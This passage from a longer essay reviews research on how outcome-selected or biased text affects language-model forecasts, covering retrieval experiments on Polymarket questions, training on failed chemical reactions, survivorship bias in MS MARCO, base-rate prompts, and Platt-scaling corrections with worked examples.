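Text can mislead a forecaster even when it reveals nothing about the outcome. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 Polymarket questions using a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Nine open models, all older than the questions, made one forecast from memory and another after searching the archive. The search tool returned only posts written before the forecast date, which was no later than the day before the market closed.

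Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, by 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. But the benefit depended on the subject. Ye and colleagues counted how often, across eight of the models, searching moved a forecast to the correct side of 50% and how often it moved one to the wrong side. Corrections outnumbered new mistakes by 16 in sports and by 12 in awards, but new mistakes outnumbered corrections by 31 in entertainment.

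Nearly all the entertainment questions were about whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart that week, and the song almost never did. The models stayed close to this base rate without the archive and were usually right. Adding the archive made the same models too optimistic on the same questions, because they treated fans' enthusiastic predictions of a hit as evidence. The argument about biased records depends on this kind of causal effect, but the optimistic text was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that training on such text has the same effect.

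The overall benefit of searching is probably overstated. To choose the 216 questions, the researchers used an automated search that was given each outcome and looked for earlier posts supporting it, then kept only the questions with strong evidence. Nobody can select new questions this way, because their outcomes aren't known yet. The researchers also balanced the sample so that 49% of the answers were yes, although 83% of the resolved yes-or-no markets in the original pool had ended in no. A tendency to believe hype would harm forecasts more in the original pool, where more of the hyped events fail to happen.

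### Putting failures back, and taking more out

Adding failures to a language model's training data serves the same purpose as the survivorship-free databases in finance. Chemists have tried it because published reactions are mostly ones that worked. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model, trained on reactions from US patents, that predicts a reaction's product from its ingredients.

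One study compared two ways of further training a language model on chemical reactions. Ordinary fine-tuning used only successful reactions. The second method also used 748 failed reactions that a chemistry program had generated. This method trained a classifier to tell successes from failures, then rewarded the language model for predictions that the classifier judged successful.

| Successful reactions available | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rewards based on successes and failures |
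|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% correct | 58.6% correct |
| 220 | 68.5% correct | 63.2% correct |

With 22 successes, ordinary fine-tuning did not improve on the original model, while adding the failures gained almost four points. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning was better, so having ten times as many successes helped more than adding the 748 failures. On a second set of reactions, from real laboratory screening, the method with failures was ahead by one to three points whether successes were few or many.

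The comparison changed the training method along with the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the failures. It also measured accuracy only on reactions that had worked. A model that wrongly expected every reaction to work would not score any lower, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence of any change in optimism.

Published reactions also lack variety. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises a 2022 study of four types of published reaction. For one type, almost 45,000 of the 75,600 reactions used the same reagent. When the researchers reproduced this concentration in the training data, prediction errors rose by about 30%. A model trained on published chemistry can therefore be inaccurate because its training data include too few kinds of experiment, even if they include enough failures.

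A better design starts with complete data and deliberately removes the failures. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* simulated the literature's bias in laboratory data where every result was known. It then identified likely failures among the unlabelled reactions and added them to the training data, which significantly improved predictions. This is close to the ideal experiment of two models and two archives, but it tested predictions of chemical reaction yields rather than a language model's forecasts.

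Gupta and MacAvaney (2022) did something similar with search engines in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*. MS MARCO is a large collection of search questions matched to passages that answer them. For each question, people looked for an answer in about ten passages found by a single search system. They found none for 38% of the training questions, and researchers who train search models on the collection leave those questions out. Most of the discarded questions were reasonable. Gupta and MacAvaney searched for answers to 50 of them with a newer model and found answers to 34 in its top ten results.

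The researchers couldn't easily restore all the missing questions, so they removed more and measured the effect. They trained one search model only on questions whose answer had been the first passage shown, and another only on questions with an answer among the first five. Compared with a model trained on the full collection, these models were up to 9.9% worse on tests with more complete answers and up to 3.5% worse on a different collection. The stricter filter also leaves fewer questions to learn from, which could explain part of the loss.

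The best model scored lower on the test questions that passed the strictest filter (0.332) than on the full set (0.365), although the questions that passed might be expected to be the easiest. The direction of the error had to be measured even though the filter was known.

These studies show that selection by outcome can harm a trained model. None measured whether such selection made a language model's probabilities too high.

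### Asking for base rates and warning about bias

Changing the prompt takes much less compute than retraining and tests a different explanation, that the model has learned the right rate but its answers don't reflect it. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 38 prompts on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the training cutoffs of the four models they used. The control prompt was only a request for a percentage.

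| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Frequency-based reasoning | 42.7% | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 45.8% | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

The two base-rate prompts lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points and improved the Brier score slightly, but the improvements were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts. The warning about overconfidence didn't bring forecasts closer to 50%. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability with each piece of evidence, made forecasts more extreme and significantly less accurate.

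If the models had learned the right base rates but not used them, a reminder should have helped more. They may not have learned the rates, or they may already have been using them. Many of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week, also had a useful base rate close to 50%.

Supplying the rate is a stronger test than asking for it. The average offset that Cho and Koshiyama measured disappeared on control questions that stated a base rate or involved simple chance. But in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gave a forecasting system the base rates for several types of question, and the effect was negligible. That system could search for more specific data, so it needed a general rate less. Adding the survival rate is more likely to help someone who asks a chatbot about a sister's ramen bar and gives it no other data.

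Prompts that try to enforce a cutoff have also improved. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their pretended cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it, with their years. They asked models whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Llama 3.3 correctly denied the event 72.0% of the time with an ordinary instruction and 89.5% with the two added steps.

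The right answer in this test was always "no", so a prompt that made the model deny everything would have scored 100%. Questions about the indirect effects of later events were harder. GPT-4o's score on them rose from 50.5% to 66.4% with the added steps, but fell to 25.1% when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. The prompt with the added steps still failed on about a third of these questions, so it can't replace a time-bounded model in a test of foresight.

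### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

One can also leave the model and the prompt alone and correct the numbers that come out. The usual method is Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and their outcomes. It works with log odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are zero at 50% and run from minus to plus infinity:

$$\text{corrected log odds} = a \times \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

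A slope $a$ below 1 pulls forecasts together, and a slope above 1 pushes them apart. The offset $b$ moves them all up or down.

For example, Nel grouped Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on Kalshi into three ranges. A slope of 0.49 and an offset of −0.28 fit the three groups almost perfectly.

| Average forecast | Log odds | After correction | Corrected forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
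| 16% | −1.66 | 0.49 × −1.66 − 0.28 = −1.09 | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.28 | 43% | 43% |
| 84% | 1.66 | 0.49 × 1.66 − 0.28 = 0.53 | 63% | 63% |

The same curve would turn a new forecast of 90% into 69%. A proper fit would use the 300 separate forecasts instead of three averages. Someone would then have to test the curve on other questions, because it may fit only the data it came from.

The fitted slope and offset can help identify the cause. In the earlier selection model, the true odds are multiplied by the reporting ratio, which adds the logarithm of the ratio to the log odds. If that were the only problem, the right correction would have a slope of 1 and an offset of minus that logarithm. With a ratio of 20, the offset is −3.0, which corrects a 69% forecast to the true rate of 10%.

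Selective detail instead produces a low slope. In the example of restaurants on side streets and busy corners, a slope of 0.2 with no offset turns the forecasts of 88% and 12% back into 60% and 40%. Claude's slope of 0.49 therefore rules out a single reporting ratio as the whole explanation. It doesn't show that hindsight is the cause, because reward training can also lower the slope by pushing forecasts towards 0 and 1.

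### Errors in opposite directions

Correcting all of a model's forecasts with a single curve fails when its errors run in opposite directions on different subjects. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of success to each of 100 new businesses and each of 100 safety inspections. Forty of the businesses succeed and 80 of the inspections go well. The overall success rate is 60%, so Platt scaling would leave the forecasts alone, although they are 20 points too high for the businesses and 20 points too low for the inspections. Correcting each subject separately would give 40% for the businesses and 80% for the inspections, and improve the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20. Applying the business correction to the inspections would lower their forecasts to 40% and double their error.

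Published forecasting systems correct their models' forecasts in opposite directions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its models hedge towards 50%, so it multiplies their log odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 1.5, for instance, would turn 80% into 89%. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, found their models overconfident that events would happen, even though the prompt told them to estimate a base rate. They move every forecast above 30% halfway back to 30%, so 80% becomes 55%. They chose this rule using the same 250 Polymarket questions on which they reported their main results, but their system also beat its rivals on 231 questions from another test, where they applied the rule unchanged.

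Fitting a separate curve for each kind of question solves this problem but leaves fewer outcomes for each fit. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) corrects forecasts from outside sources with a compromise that mixes a curve for the specific kind of question with a general one. The specific curve gets a weight of $n/(n+50)$, where $n$ is the number of known outcomes of that kind, so its weight is 17% with 10 outcomes and 90% with 450. Murphy similarly let the offset vary by source, which brought small gains for an older model, Kimi K2.5, but no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

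If only the average forecast is wrong, a base rate may be enough to correct it. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) corrects weekly stock market forecasts this way, by shifting their log odds. The shift is recalculated each week from the forecasts made so far and the outcomes known by then. It moves the average forecast to the market's long-run record but keeps the variation from week to week. For restaurants, Bureau of Labor Statistics survival tables could supply the base rate.

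The outcomes used to fit the curve also have to include the failures. If the curve were fitted to the earlier archive, in which 69% of ventures succeeded, it would leave a model's forecast of 69% unchanged, although the true success rate was 10%.
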